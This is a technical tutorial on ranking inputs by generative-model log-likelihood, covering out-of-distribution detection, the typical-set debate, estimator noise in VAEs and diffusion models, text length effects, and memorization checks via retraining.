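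Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation for the image results. They argue first that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In their coin example, the typical set contains all sequences with close to 75% heads. Replacing one of them with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is just as small and has a higher total probability, so smallness and high probability can't justify leaving out the all-heads sequence. The typical set is distinctive because its members are almost equally probable, but detecting foreign inputs doesn't require that.

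This argument seems right but incomplete. Most people would still be suspicious of 100 heads in a row, because they can think of another process, a two-headed coin, that would make this result certain. Neither the density nor the typical set accounts for that process. Andi Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argues along these lines that low density was never the right criterion, so the image results are not a paradox.

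Zhang and colleagues also note that if the two sources overlap, perfect detection is impossible and a wrong model can outperform the exact one. Li and colleagues give an example of a wrong model doing better, with normal data centred on 0 and foreign data centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the normal data separates the two with an AUC of 0.855. A model wrongly centred on −2 has a KL divergence of 2 nats but an AUC of 0.921, because its density falls as values rise above −2 and the foreign data tend to have higher values than the normal data.

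Zhang and colleagues produced the effect with image models. They treated a trained Glow as the true distribution, drew 40,000 images from it, and trained a smaller Glow on them. The smaller model fit the generated images less well than the true one (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it was better at distinguishing them from celebrity faces (AUC of 0.98 against 0.96).

They find it more plausible that the supports of the image collections don't overlap. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a source of animals and vehicles, even with infinitely many draws. The exact density of every house number would then be zero and the AUC would be 1, so the high rank the model gives house numbers must be an error in the model. As their million-item example showed, that error can be tiny in total probability. Reparametrization wouldn't change the ranking, because a density of zero remains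 zero in any coordinates. They concede that their assumption about the supports can't be tested.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the pixels makes the density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. They also distrust intuitions about supports in high dimensions, because intuition does badly there even with a Gaussian. The noise does remove the guarantee that foreign images rank last in every representation, but it doesn't explain why they should rank first in ordinary pixel values. Suppose a house number differs from every picture the source can produce by at least 10 brightness levels (root mean square), and the noise has a standard deviation of one level. Over 3,072 values, a mismatch of 10 levels lowers the log density by 3,072 × 10²/2 = 153,600 nats, which leaves the house number more than 100,000 nats below a typical photograph. For the typical-set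 explanation to work, the source would have to produce pictures much closer to house numbers than that.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the model's distribution from the true one. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote about the model's typical set, and a model can give house numbers a high density but a negligible total probability whether or not the true distribution does. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) combines the two views by taking the true density of foreign images to be about zero and describing the model's density as high only in a tiny volume around them. This fits the fact that the problem arises when the foreign images are simpler than the training images.

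Recent experiments lend more support to estimation error. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that autoregressive models, flows and diffusion models all assign higher density to simple images. They still did so when retrained on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, and even on a single such image. With nearly all simple images removed from the training data, this pattern can hardly be a faithful estimate of that data's density. But the paper doesn't explain what causes the pattern, and the true density of house-number images remains unknown. Researchers continue to build on the typical-set view, for example in *SCOPED* (2025), a detector based on diffusion models.

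### Real photographs do not form a thin shell

A typicality test for single inputs works best if real data all have nearly the same log-likelihood. If you drew 50,000 random samples from a standard normal distribution with 4,096 dimensions, their log-likelihoods would span about 400 nats. Guth and colleagues scored 50,000 photographs with 4,096 pixels each, and those log-likelihoods span the 32,000 nats mentioned earlier.

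A test set can contain some images that are much less probable than others because the share of images at a given density level equals the density times the volume at that level. Images of very different densities all turn up in the sample, so the volume must shrink almost as fast as the density grows. The same trade-off produces the thin shell of the bell curve, but there the two balance at only one distance from the centre, whereas for photographs they nearly balance over an enormous range.

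This weakens the typical-set argument as a way to judge single images. Any band of log-likelihoods wide enough to include most real photographs will also include many foreign images. High density isn't suspicious in itself, because genuine photographs of small objects on blank backgrounds also have it. The theorem behind the typical set still holds for large batches, since the average log-likelihood of many independent draws approaches the expected value. The test by Nalisnick and colleagues can be applied to batches, but a ranking has to order single inputs.

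The measurements don't show whether foreign images have a high true density. If simple photographs are the densest, simple foreign images might lie near them and have a similar density, as the typical-set view holds. But a general bias of neural networks toward simple images would produce the same pattern, and both of Guth and colleagues' models could have that bias.

Text generated by language models behaves more like the coin. According to *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026), the average log-likelihood per token of a long text generated by a model approaches a value set by that model's own uncertainty at each step. This result does not cover text written by people. It also concerns only averages per token, and a difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough to reorder candidate answers.

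### State what the density is measured against

Before ranking anything by density, it helps to write down the representation in which density should be meaningful, and why. Density is defined relative to a notion of volume, which mathematicians call the reference measure. For payments, the statement might be "density per unit of log amount, because a doubling matters equally at any size". For images, it would specify the colour values, the resolution and any added noise. For text, it would specify whether the items to be ranked are token sequences, strings or meanings.

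The next check is to rank the inputs in a second representation that would be equally easy to defend. This requires no retraining, since the change-of-variables formula converts the scores. Going from raw amounts to logarithms, for example, adds log x to the log-likelihood of each x. Kasieczka and colleagues likewise advise trying several coordinate systems. The two rankings can then be compared on the part of the list that somebody will act on, such as the bottom 1%. If the two versions of that part share only a fifth of their entries, as they did for the particle collisions, improving the model's fit won't show which one to use. Choosing between them requires a reason to prefer one representation, such as knowledge of what the anomalies look like.

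## Checking that the per-example numbers can be compared

The next step after choosing a representation is to check that the software reports the model's log-density in it. Some programs instead return a bound or a random estimate, whose error can vary between examples. Autoregressive models and most normalizing flows compute exact values, so their main risks are inconsistent preprocessing and inputs of different lengths.

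### Bounds from variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder reports a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Write q for the model, z for its hidden variables and e(z|x) for the encoder's guess at the hidden variables behind an input x. Then

log q(x) = bound(x) + KL(e(z|x) ‖ q(z|x)),

where q(z|x) is the distribution of hidden variables that the model really implies for x. The last term is the gap, and it can reverse the order of two examples. Suppose image A has a log-likelihood of −1,000 nats and a gap of 25, while image B has −1,010 and a gap of 5. The program reports −1,025 for A and −1,015 for B, which is the wrong order.

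You can shrink the gap by drawing k values of z from the encoder, averaging the ratios q(x, z)/e(z|x), and taking the logarithm of that average. With k = 1 the result is, on average, the ordinary bound, and *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) shows that a larger k can only tighten it. According to *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018), the bound is tight when the averaged ratio varies little from one set of draws to the next. You can therefore test whether the numbers are comparable by scoring the same examples with k = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and counting how many pairs switch order at each step.

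A ranking that stops changing may still be wrong. If only one encoder draw in a million lands where the model's hidden variables lie, a thousand draws will nearly always miss, and the score will settle far too low. *A Tutorial on VAEs* (2020) warns that a poor encoder may require too many draws to be practical.

The errors are also lopsided. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, note that such an estimate exceeds the true log-likelihood by b nats or more with probability at most e^(−b). This again follows from Markov's inequality, which sets no similar limit on estimates that are too low. A high score is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a low score may mean either that the input is rare or that the encoder failed on it. If you plan to act on the lowest-scoring examples, it makes sense to use most of the extra draws on them.

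Wu and colleagues used a more accurate method, annealed importance sampling, which moves from a simple distribution of hidden variables to the one that fits the input, in this case through 10,000 intermediate steps. To check its accuracy, they applied it to 1,000 inputs that the model itself had generated, for which the hidden variables are known. The method normally gives a lower bound, and running it backwards from the known hidden variables gives an upper bound. The error can be no larger than the gap between the two. This check works only for generated inputs, and real ones may be harder. Wu and colleagues found the importance-weighted bound reasonably accurate overall but misleading in some cases.

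### Random estimates from diffusion models

To compute a log-likelihood, a diffusion model follows an input along a path from data to noise and adds up how much the flow expands or compresses space at each point. The amount at each point is the trace of a matrix of derivatives, which takes a lot of computation to find exactly for large inputs. Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace by multiplying the matrix by a random vector, called a probe, and taking the dot product of the result with the same probe. The estimate is correct on average but varies with the probe.

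Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues (2026), in *StAD*, measured this noise on a model of the errors in galaxy brightness measurements across 26 wavelength bands, which is small enough for exact computation. If the noise follows a bell curve, we can use their standard deviations to calculate how often two galaxies whose true log-likelihoods differ by 5 nats would be ranked in the wrong order.

| Probes | Standard deviation of the error | Chance that the two swap places |
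|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.12 nats | 28% |
| 2 | 4.37 nats | 21% |
| 4 | 3.08 nats | 13% |
| 8 | 2.14 nats | 5% |

A ranking relies on each number separately, so noise that is negligible in training can matter here. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes a single probe per input as common practice and calls the effect of the noise negligible, on the grounds that training by stochastic gradient descent tolerates noisy gradients. *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher* (2025) reports that random approximations can speed up the evaluation of whole models but fall short for single samples.

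To test for this problem, score a few hundred examples ten times each with new random seeds. (If the seed is fixed, every run returns the same ranking, errors included.) Let w be the standard deviation of repeated scores for one example, and b the standard deviation of the average scores across examples, after removing what is left of the noise in those averages. If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, the noise puts a share

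arctan(w/b)/π

of pairs in the wrong order. That is 3% when w is a tenth of b and 25% when the two are equal. Averaging n runs divides w by √n. The value of b should come from the examples that will actually compete with each other, such as twenty answers to one question.

b is large for varied photographs. On CIFAR-10, Jagwani and colleagues found a standard deviation between images of 0.583 bits per dimension, or about 1,240 nats per image. Using two probes instead of one lowered it only to 0.580, so little of the spread came from noise. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) used two probes per image to pick out the most and least likely CIFAR-10 images. Noise should not change which images are at these extremes, but it may change the order of two images in the middle of the list.

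Repeating the calculation can't reveal a systematic error. Jagwani and colleagues trained a second network to predict the expansion of space directly. Its predictions don't depend on a seed, but their errors on the galaxies had a standard deviation of 3.41 nats. Finding such errors requires comparing the predictions with the exact trace on a few examples, or at least with a different estimator. On small ImageNet photographs, the scores computed with this network had a correlation of about 0.98 with those computed with two probes. For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, this correlation means that the two methods order about 6% of pairs differently.

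Diffusion models that provide a lower bound have the same problem as variational autoencoders. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* gives a formula for the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood of a single image, which grows with the network's errors on noisy versions of that image. The formula requires the exact gradients of the model's density, which are unknown. The paper derives a computable limit on the average gap over generated images, but the gap for an individual image can exceed it.

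### Energies with a separate constant for each cluster

Energies rank inputs correctly only if the same normalizing total applies to all of them, and some training methods do not meet this condition. Score matching fits only the gradient of the energy, which is how the energy changes when the input changes slightly. The total drops out of the gradient, so training takes less computation. But the difference in energy between two clusters is the sum of the gradients along a path from one to the other, and if no data lie on that path, training does not ensure that the gradients there are right.

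Guth and colleagues demonstrate this with an equal mixture of two 1,000-dimensional Gaussians, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all draws lie close to one of two spherical shells, with radii of about 32 and 126. The true log-density is about 1,386 nats (1,000 × log 4) higher on the inner shell. A network trained by score matching on 100,000 draws learned accurate gradients on both shells but not in the empty space between them. Its energies were therefore wrong by a different constant on each shell, so no single correction could fix both. The estimated energy difference between the shells changed when the network was retrained from different random initial weights. Half of all random pairs contain one point from each shell, and a bad enough error in this difference would reverse the ranking in nearly all of those pairs.

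The remedy, dual score matching, also fits the derivative of the energy with respect to the noise level. Training adds noise of variance t to a clean input x, which gives a noisy input y. In d dimensions, the true energy at y changes with t at a rate equal to the average of

d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²)

over all clean inputs that could have produced y. Both x and y are known during training, so this expression can serve as the target for the network's derivative. As the noise grows, the two shells blur into each other. A path that starts on one shell, rises to a high noise level and comes down on the other passes only through regions with training data, so the energy difference along it is well determined. At the highest noise level the distribution is nearly a bell curve with a known entropy, which fixes the one remaining constant. In the demonstration, this method recovered the true log-density.

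Guth and colleagues do not prove that it always will, and they warn that the energy is unconstrained outside the support of the data. They estimate the error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, based on the disagreement between two models trained on separate halves of their photographs. For an image with 4,096 values, that is about 94 nats, which is far too large an error for estimating which of two kinds of picture is more common. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to noise that is correlated or varies between pixels, so that a single constant holds for all such kinds of noise.

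You can test an energy-based model for this fault by training it twice from different initial weights and subtracting one set of scores from the other. The average difference is harmless if it is the same in every cluster, but if it varies between clusters, scores from different clusters can't be compared.

### Integer data and continuous densities

Narrow spikes on the integers can greatly raise a continuous model's density there. For a pixel with 256 possible values, a model could divide its probability evenly among spikes 0.001 wide, one at each integer. Its density at every integer would be 1,000 times that of a flat model. This adds 6.9 nats to the log-density per value, or about 21,200 nats for a small colour image with 3,072 values.

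To prove that uniform noise removes this loophole, Theis and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. For any integer image x with noise u,

average over u of log q(x + u) ≤ log (average over u of q(x + u)) = log Q(x).

Q(x) is the total probability that the model gives to all noisy versions of x. It can't exceed one, so the average log-likelihood of the noisy image can't exceed zero. The spiked model now scores very poorly, because the noise nearly always moves a value off its spike to a point where the density is zero.

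The inequality holds for each image separately, so the noisy score is another lower bound whose gap can vary from image to image. If the density is flat across the noisy versions of an image, the gap is zero. Suppose instead that for one pixel value the density is 0.019 on half of the interval and 0.001 on the other half. The logarithm of the average density, 0.01, is −4.61, but the average of the logarithms is −5.44, which leaves a gap of 0.83 nats. Over 3,072 such values, the gap adds up to about 2,550 nats.

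If the density has spikes at the integer pixel values, the log-likelihood drops sharply when noise is added to the raw integers. To see whether the gap between the average log-density and the logarithm of the average density affects the order, one can score each image both ways over many noise draws and compare the two rankings. For large images, the logarithm of the average density needs very many draws to converge.

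*Information-Theoretic Diffusion* (Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2023) uses another check for diffusion models. A model whose density had spikes at the integers would be unusually good at removing faint noise, because it could round each value to the nearest integer. The pretrained models in the paper were clearly worse at this than versions with rounding added, so they had not formed spikes.

### Preprocessing and type of estimate

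Guth and colleagues warn that shifts of 0.5 bits per dimension or more can distort comparisons between models. Such shifts can also distort a ranking if they affect only some of the examples. On a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, 0.5 bits per dimension is about 4,260 nats.

Preprocessing can affect the scores. Two versions of ImageNet64 differ in how the photographs were shrunk. One used anti-aliasing, which smooths fine detail and lowers the entropy, accounting for a difference of about 0.3 bits per dimension. If a collection mixes the two, its ranking could partly reflect the resizing method. Resizing the same originals both ways would show how much their scores change.

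The conversion from continuous to discrete probabilities accounts for 0.1 to 0.5 bits per dimension, and modelling discrete data directly can improve scores by more than 2 bits per dimension. The type of estimate can matter as much. Kong and colleagues scored one pretrained diffusion model on CIFAR-10 in two ways and got −3.58 and −4.09 bits per dimension, a difference of almost 1,100 nats per image. Scores from different estimators therefore aren't comparable, even if they come from the same network.

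### Texts of different lengths

A language model's log-likelihood for a text is a sum over its tokens, so it usually falls as the text gets longer. Many programs report the average per token instead, which can reverse the ranking of two texts.

| Text | Tokens | Total log-likelihood | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | −30 nats | −3.0 nats |
| Long | 100 | −200 nats | −2.0 nats |

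The short text scores 170 nats higher on the total, and the long one scores 1 nat per token higher on the average. Only the total is the log-probability of the text, so it is the right score for finding the single most probable string. The total must include the log-probability of the end-of-text marker. Otherwise, it is the log-probability that a text begins with this string, and a text could never score lower than its own continuation.

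An engineer looking for garbled documents would do better with the average per token, since the total would mostly flag long ones. But the average depends on how the tokenizer splits words. A rare name with a total log-probability of −12 nats averages −12 as a single token and −3 as four tokens. Dividing the total by the number of characters avoids this. Whichever score you use, it helps to plot it against length and rank the texts within narrow bands of length. If an example is extreme in the full list but ordinary within its band, its rank in the full list mostly reflects its length.

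### Density estimates built from samples

When a model provides no density, as with generative adversarial networks, researchers have sometimes estimated one from its samples. A kernel or Parzen window estimate places a small bell curve on each of, say, 10,000 samples and averages the curves. Theis and colleagues show that this can fail badly on images of handwritten digits. Real training images, used as samples from the true distribution, scored 243 nats. A model that only repeats 10,000 cluster centres, computed from the training images by k-means, scored highest, at 313 nats. Its actual log-likelihood on new images is minus infinity, because it gives zero density to anything but those centres.

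In high dimensions, the bell curve closest to an input usually dominates the average. The estimate then mostly measures the distance from the input to the nearest sample, and k-means places its centres to keep these distances short. Ranking examples by this estimate therefore sorts them by how closely they resemble a stored picture. Adding samples improves the estimate too slowly. Even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels, Theis and colleagues found that getting close to the true value would take an infeasible number of samples.

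In *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014) improved the method by sampling the hidden variables and averaging the input's density given each sample. They proved that this estimate is a lower bound on average and converges to the true value. With 30,000 samples, it came within 0.5 nats of the exact answer for a tiny model with five hidden units, but even 150,000 samples were far too few for larger models.

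| Model | Estimate from 150,000 samples | Annealed importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | −325 nats | −57 nats |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | −170 nats | −64.1 nats |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | −132 nats | −76.5 nats |

The two methods rank the three models in opposite orders. Bengio and colleagues attribute the low estimates to samplers that move too slowly between the clusters of a well-trained model. They also caution that annealed importance sampling tends to overestimate the likelihood for such models, so the right-hand column may be somewhat too high. These results are averages over a test set, but a single input would also score too low if it came from a cluster that the sampler rarely visits. If the ranking has to reflect density, it is safer to train a model that defines a density.

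## Comparing training and test likelihood histograms

Once the log-likelihoods are comparable, the easiest check on the model itself is to plot separate histograms of them for training examples, held-out examples, and samples generated by the model. The training and held-out histograms differ if the model assigns higher likelihood to the examples it trained on. The held-out and sample histograms differ if the model gives some range of log-likelihoods too much or too little total probability.

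### Preparing the scores

All three groups need scores from the final model. The training loss logged during a run can't be used because it comes from earlier versions of the weights, often applied to augmented images (randomly flipped or cropped copies). Augmentation and any random disabling of parts of the network should be off during scoring. Kolesnikov, Pinto and Tschannen (2024) warn in *Jet*, a paper on a normalizing flow for images, that modern chips often multiply matrices in half precision. This can destroy most of the randomness in the uniform noise added to pixel values and make log-likelihoods look too good. If only one group is scored in half precision, its histogram can shift for that reason alone.

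Generated samples must go through the same steps as real data. A continuous image model produces fractional pixel values, so you round them down to integers and add fresh noise, as you do for photographs. A language model should sample at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged, and without excluding unlikely tokens. Otherwise the texts come from a different distribution than the one used to compute the log-likelihoods.

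Some test examples look like training examples because they are near-duplicates of them. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 and the related dataset CIFAR-100. They trained a small classifier, used its internal features to find the closest training image for each test image, and inspected the pairs by hand, starting with the closest. In CIFAR-10 they found 286 duplicates between the test and training sets and another 39 within the test set, together about 3% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 10% in CIFAR-100. Most pairs came from the same camera shot with different colours, scaling or position, so a search for identical files would have missed them.

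If a fraction f of the test images are duplicates of training images and score like them, the measured gap is 1 − f times the real one. This hardly matters when f is 3%, but at 10% the measured gap is a tenth too small. It is best to find duplicates before training and keep all copies of an image on the same side of the split. Deleting them only from the test set removes often-copied kinds of picture from the test histogram but not from the training histogram.

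### Plotting and testing

The histograms should use the same axis and bins, and show shares instead of counts because the groups usually differ in size. A logarithmic vertical scale makes the tails easier to see. Comparing only the means can be misleading. For example, the log-probabilities that Guth and colleagues computed for photographs have a heavy tail on the high side and a much lighter one on the low side, so a few very simple images can move the mean. Comparing the 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% quantiles shows whether the whole distribution has shifted or only one end of it.

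You can then use a two-sample test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The t-test compares the means. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. It calculates the fraction of each group that falls below a given score, and uses the largest difference between the two fractions at any score. With tens of thousands of examples, both tests will detect differences too small to matter, so a confidence interval for the size of the difference is more informative.

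Suppose log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 1,240 nats, the value Jagwani and colleagues found for a diffusion model on CIFAR-10. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, the standard error of the gap is

1,240 × √(1/50,000 + 1/10,000) = 13.6 nats,

so a 95% interval extends about 27 nats either way. This covers the luck of which images are in the two groups, but not how much the gap would change if you retrained the model.

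### What the gap means for a ranking

The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 3.386 bits per dimension on training images and 3.464 on test images, a gap of 166 nats per image. On FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures with 784 values each, the scores were 2.902 and 2.958, a gap of about 30 nats per image.

The training and test examples come from the same source, so the main systematic difference between them is that the model has trained on one set. The gap between their average log-likelihoods is roughly the average memorization score. A typical CIFAR-10 test image would have had a log-likelihood about 166 nats higher if it had been in the training set.

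This matters most when training and new examples are ranked together. A bank might rank this month's payments alongside the payments from last year that it used to train the model, or an engineer might add new documents to an old training collection and drop the least likely ones. The old examples then rank too high because training on them raised their likelihoods. How much this changes the ranking depends on the spread of the scores. The table assumes a gap of 166 nats and bell-shaped distributions.

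| Standard deviation of the scores | Chance that a random training example outranks a random new one | New examples below a threshold that flags 1% of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 39 nats | 99.9% | 97% |
| 300 nats | 65% | 3.8% |
| 1,240 nats | 54% | 1.4% |

For a varied collection of photographs, as in the last row, the effect on the whole list is modest, but new images are still 40% more likely to be flagged than training images. If two similar photographs differ by 20 nats in true log-density and the model trained on only one of them, that photograph's 166-nat advantage will usually determine their order. Scoring the training examples with a model that did not train on them removes this advantage.

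If every example in the list is new, none of them has this advantage. A gap between training and test scores can still indicate ranking errors, because a model that has fitted chance features of its training sample will also score new inputs wrongly. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and the model is the same distribution centred on the average of n training examples. Its training score exceeds its test score by d/n nats on average, and its KL divergence is about half of that. With 3,072 dimensions and 10 training examples, the gap is 307 nats and the model puts 13% of pairs of new examples in the wrong order. With 1,000 training examples, the gap is 3 nats and the model misorders 1.4% of pairs.

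No such formula exists for neural networks, but more data has the same effect. Kolesnikov and colleagues' flow quickly overfitted the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1k but showed little overfitting on ImageNet-21k, which is more than ten times larger. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that a diffusion model's test loss eventually starts to rise while its training loss keeps falling, and that this happens later in training when there are more training images. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million training steps.

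In a diffusion model, the gap between training and test data may be easier to see at some noise levels than in the total log-likelihood. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, added noise to training and validation images and measured how well the image models EDM and EDM2 could restore them. The difference in error between the two sets grew with training time and model size, and was concentrated at intermediate noise levels. They explain this with a small mathematical model. Under heavy noise, the best estimate is close to the average of all training images, whatever the original image. Under faint noise, the noisy image is already nearly the right answer. In between, a closely fitted model's estimate shifts toward the nearest training images, which reduces the error on those images and increases it on new ones. It therefore makes sense to plot the restoration errors separately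 for each noise level, as well as the total log-likelihood.

### Tails, humps and reversed gaps

Sometimes the two histograms agree except for a tail of very low scores that appears only in the test data. One way to measure this tail is to count the test examples that score below the 0.1th percentile of the training scores. With 10,000 test examples, you would expect about 10, and 30 would be far more than chance explains. The test set may contain damaged files or a kind of example that the training set lacks. Or the training set may contain equally rare examples that the model has memorized, which raises their scores out of the tail. In that case, ranking training and test examples together would place the rare test examples at the bottom, but not the equally rare training examples.

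Two humps in both histograms usually mean that the data contain two groups with different typical scores. The groups may be different kinds of example, such as drawings and photographs, or they may come from differences in processing, such as the two ways of shrinking ImageNet photographs. Colouring the histogram by file source, image size or text length often shows the cause. If the humps have different heights in training and test data, the split was probably not random.

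A test histogram shifted toward higher likelihoods than the training histogram is rarely a good sign. Likely causes are augmentation left on for the training images, a test set with simpler examples, or a preprocessing mistake.

### The model's own samples

Comparing training with test data can only reveal errors that depend on which examples the model trained on. The model described earlier has a log-density that is wrong by plus or minus 50 nats, with the sign set by a coin flip for each possible input. The flips don't depend on the split, so the training and test histograms agree up to sampling error, even though the model misorders a quarter of close pairs.

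The third histogram can reveal this model's errors. The model overrates nearly all of its own samples but underrates half of the test data, so its samples score 50 nats higher on average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1,240 nats, that difference is too small to see in a plot. But with 10,000 samples and 10,000 test images, the 95% interval for the difference in means extends about 34 nats either way, so a comparison of means would probably be enough to detect it.

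The same comparison can be made for language models. The average negative log-likelihood of a model's own samples is its entropy, and on real text it is the model's loss. For a perfect model, the two are equal. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found that the entropy per word drifts upward as a model generates more text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on models with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a real text and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the models assigned less and less probability to their own tokens as the continuations grew longer, while their loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly.

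Larger models were hardly better on these texts, though they improved on computer code. Cao and colleagues estimate that reducing the mismatch tenfold would take 10 billion times as much data if it scales as their theory predicts for stories. Lower temperatures and instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) both reduced the entropy but raised the loss on human text, so a match obtained this way would not mean the model had become more accurate.

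These results show that the models' distributions differ from that of human text, but they are weaker evidence about how well the models rank texts. One odd token can spoil the rest of a text that a model generates, but this doesn't happen when the model scores a human text, because it predicts each token from what the person wrote. The mixture of 1% good model and 99% white noise is an extreme case, since it produces awful samples but still ranks examples well.

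Image models have also shown a mismatch between the log-likelihoods of generated samples and training data. In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues estimated each model's entropy in two ways, from samples and from training data. The samples' log-likelihoods were more spread out, which made the typicality test less sensitive. With Glow trained on clothing, the test flagged every batch of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in various typefaces, when it used the training data, but none when it used samples.

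Matching histograms for samples and test data don't prove that a model is good either. A model that treats all brightness levels as equally likely gives every image the same score, so all three histograms are the same single spike and the model cannot rank the images.

### Different data with the same histogram

A histogram of log-likelihoods reduces each input to one number, and very different sets of inputs can produce the same histogram. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a score gives the same value to different inputs, even a score computed from the exact density of the data, then some other distribution has the same distribution of scores as the data. The score then separates the two with an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance.

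The proof constructs such a distribution by moving probability between inputs that have the same score, which leaves the frequency of every score unchanged. Any rule based only on the score therefore flags inputs from the new distribution as often as inputs from the original, whether it uses one threshold or an upper and a lower one.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a standard bell curve in two dimensions. The log-density of a point depends only on its distance r from the centre and equals −1.84 − r²/2. They change the samples in two ways:

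- They flip the sign of the second coordinate wherever the two coordinates have opposite signs. Two of the four quadrants are then empty.
- They move every point onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The point (3, 4), at distance 5, goes to about (3.54, 3.54).

The three collections look clearly different when plotted, but their log-density histograms are identical. Typicality tests on single inputs also fail, because they use only the difference between an input's log-density and a fixed average.

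The theorem doesn't determine how often such coincidences occur with real data, but Nalisnick and colleagues found two in their 2019 experiments. Glow trained on celebrity faces gave nearly the same histogram for the faces and for the animals, vehicles and other objects of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PixelCNN trained on clothing did the same for clothing and NotMNIST letters. The tests based on log-likelihoods flagged at most 1% of batches of 25 letter images, no more than they flagged for batches of real clothing images.

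A test that also used the gradient of the log-likelihood, meaning how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly, flagged all batches of 10 letter images. But it flagged only 27% of batches of 10 handwritten digits, while the likelihood tests flagged all of them. This is an example of the theorem's trade-off, in which every test gives up some ability to detect one kind of foreign data in exchange for the ability to detect another. The results also depend on the model, since a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing images gave the letters clearly different scores.

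### What a match leaves open

Matching training and test histograms don't show how a model scores inputs from other datasets, because neither histogram includes any. Glow's training and test histograms for CIFAR-10 overlapped heavily, but the model still assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

A histogram also doesn't show which example received which score. If you randomly shuffled the log-likelihoods among the test images, the histogram would stay the same, but the ranking would be worthless.

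A small gap can also hide strong memorization of a few examples. If 50 of 50,000 training images each gain 1,000 nats, the training average rises by only 1 nat, well within the 27-nat interval calculated above.

| Comparison | What a match supports | What it leaves open | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | The model does not favour its training examples much on average | Errors common to both groups, single memorized examples, and the order within the histogram | Overfitting, or a difference in content or preprocessing between the groups |
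| Model samples and test data | The model gives each range of scores about the right total probability | Whether the right inputs within each range receive that probability, and how inputs from other sources rank | The model's distribution differs from the data's, or the sampling settings changed it; real examples may still be in the right order |

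## Checking for memorized examples and unstable rankings by retraining

The average gap between training and test scores can be close to zero even if the model has memorized a few examples. To find those examples, you have to retrain the model with some examples left out. Retraining also shows how much the ranking depends on which data the model was trained on.

### The memorization score

An example's memorization score is

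log P(x | all the data) − log P(x | all the data except x).

This definition comes from *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021). P is the density at x averaged over many training runs with different initial weights and orders of training examples. The score therefore describes a training procedure rather than a single trained model. A score of 10 means the density at x is about 22,000 (e^10) times as high when the training data include x. A score of zero means including x makes no difference.

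Computing the score exactly would take several training runs for every example in the collection. Van den Burg and Williams use cross-validation instead:

1. Split the data at random into 10 equal parts.
2. Train 10 models, each on all the data except one part.
3. Record the log-likelihood that each model gives to every example.
4. Repeat with nine more random splits, which makes 100 models in total.
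5. For each example, average the densities from the 90 models that trained on it and take the logarithm. Do the same for the 10 models that did not, and subtract.

All 100 models train on the same amount of data, so the score doesn't reflect a difference in sample size. Every example also has a score from the 10 models that weren't trained on it, and these scores give a ranking free of memorization. Comparing that ranking with the final model's ranking shows which examples moved up because they were in the training data.

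This method can miss memorized images that have duplicates in the data. If an image has one duplicate, a random split puts both in the same part only about 10% of the time. The rest of the time, the model that leaves out the image still trains on its duplicate, so the memorization score is near zero. Keeping all copies of an image in the same part avoids this.

Averaging densities can also inflate the scores. When log-likelihoods vary a lot between runs, the run with the highest density dominates the average, and the highest density among 90 runs trained on the example is usually greater than the highest among 10 runs trained without it. If an example's log-likelihood is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 10 nats, its memorization score will be about 7 nats too high on average, even if training on the example has no effect. Averaging log-likelihoods instead removes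 this bias, and *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization that way.

### Memorized examples can look ordinary

Van den Burg and Williams computed the scores for variational autoencoders trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces (CelebA).

| Training data | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
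|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, low learning rate | −13 | 3.5 | 80 |
| MNIST, high learning rate | −18 | 4.4 | 210 |
| CIFAR-10 | −180 | 97 | 900 |
| CelebA | −450 | 60 | 6,500 |

Training on an example should not normally make it less likely, so the negative scores are probably mostly noise. Positive scores of a similar size could be noise too.

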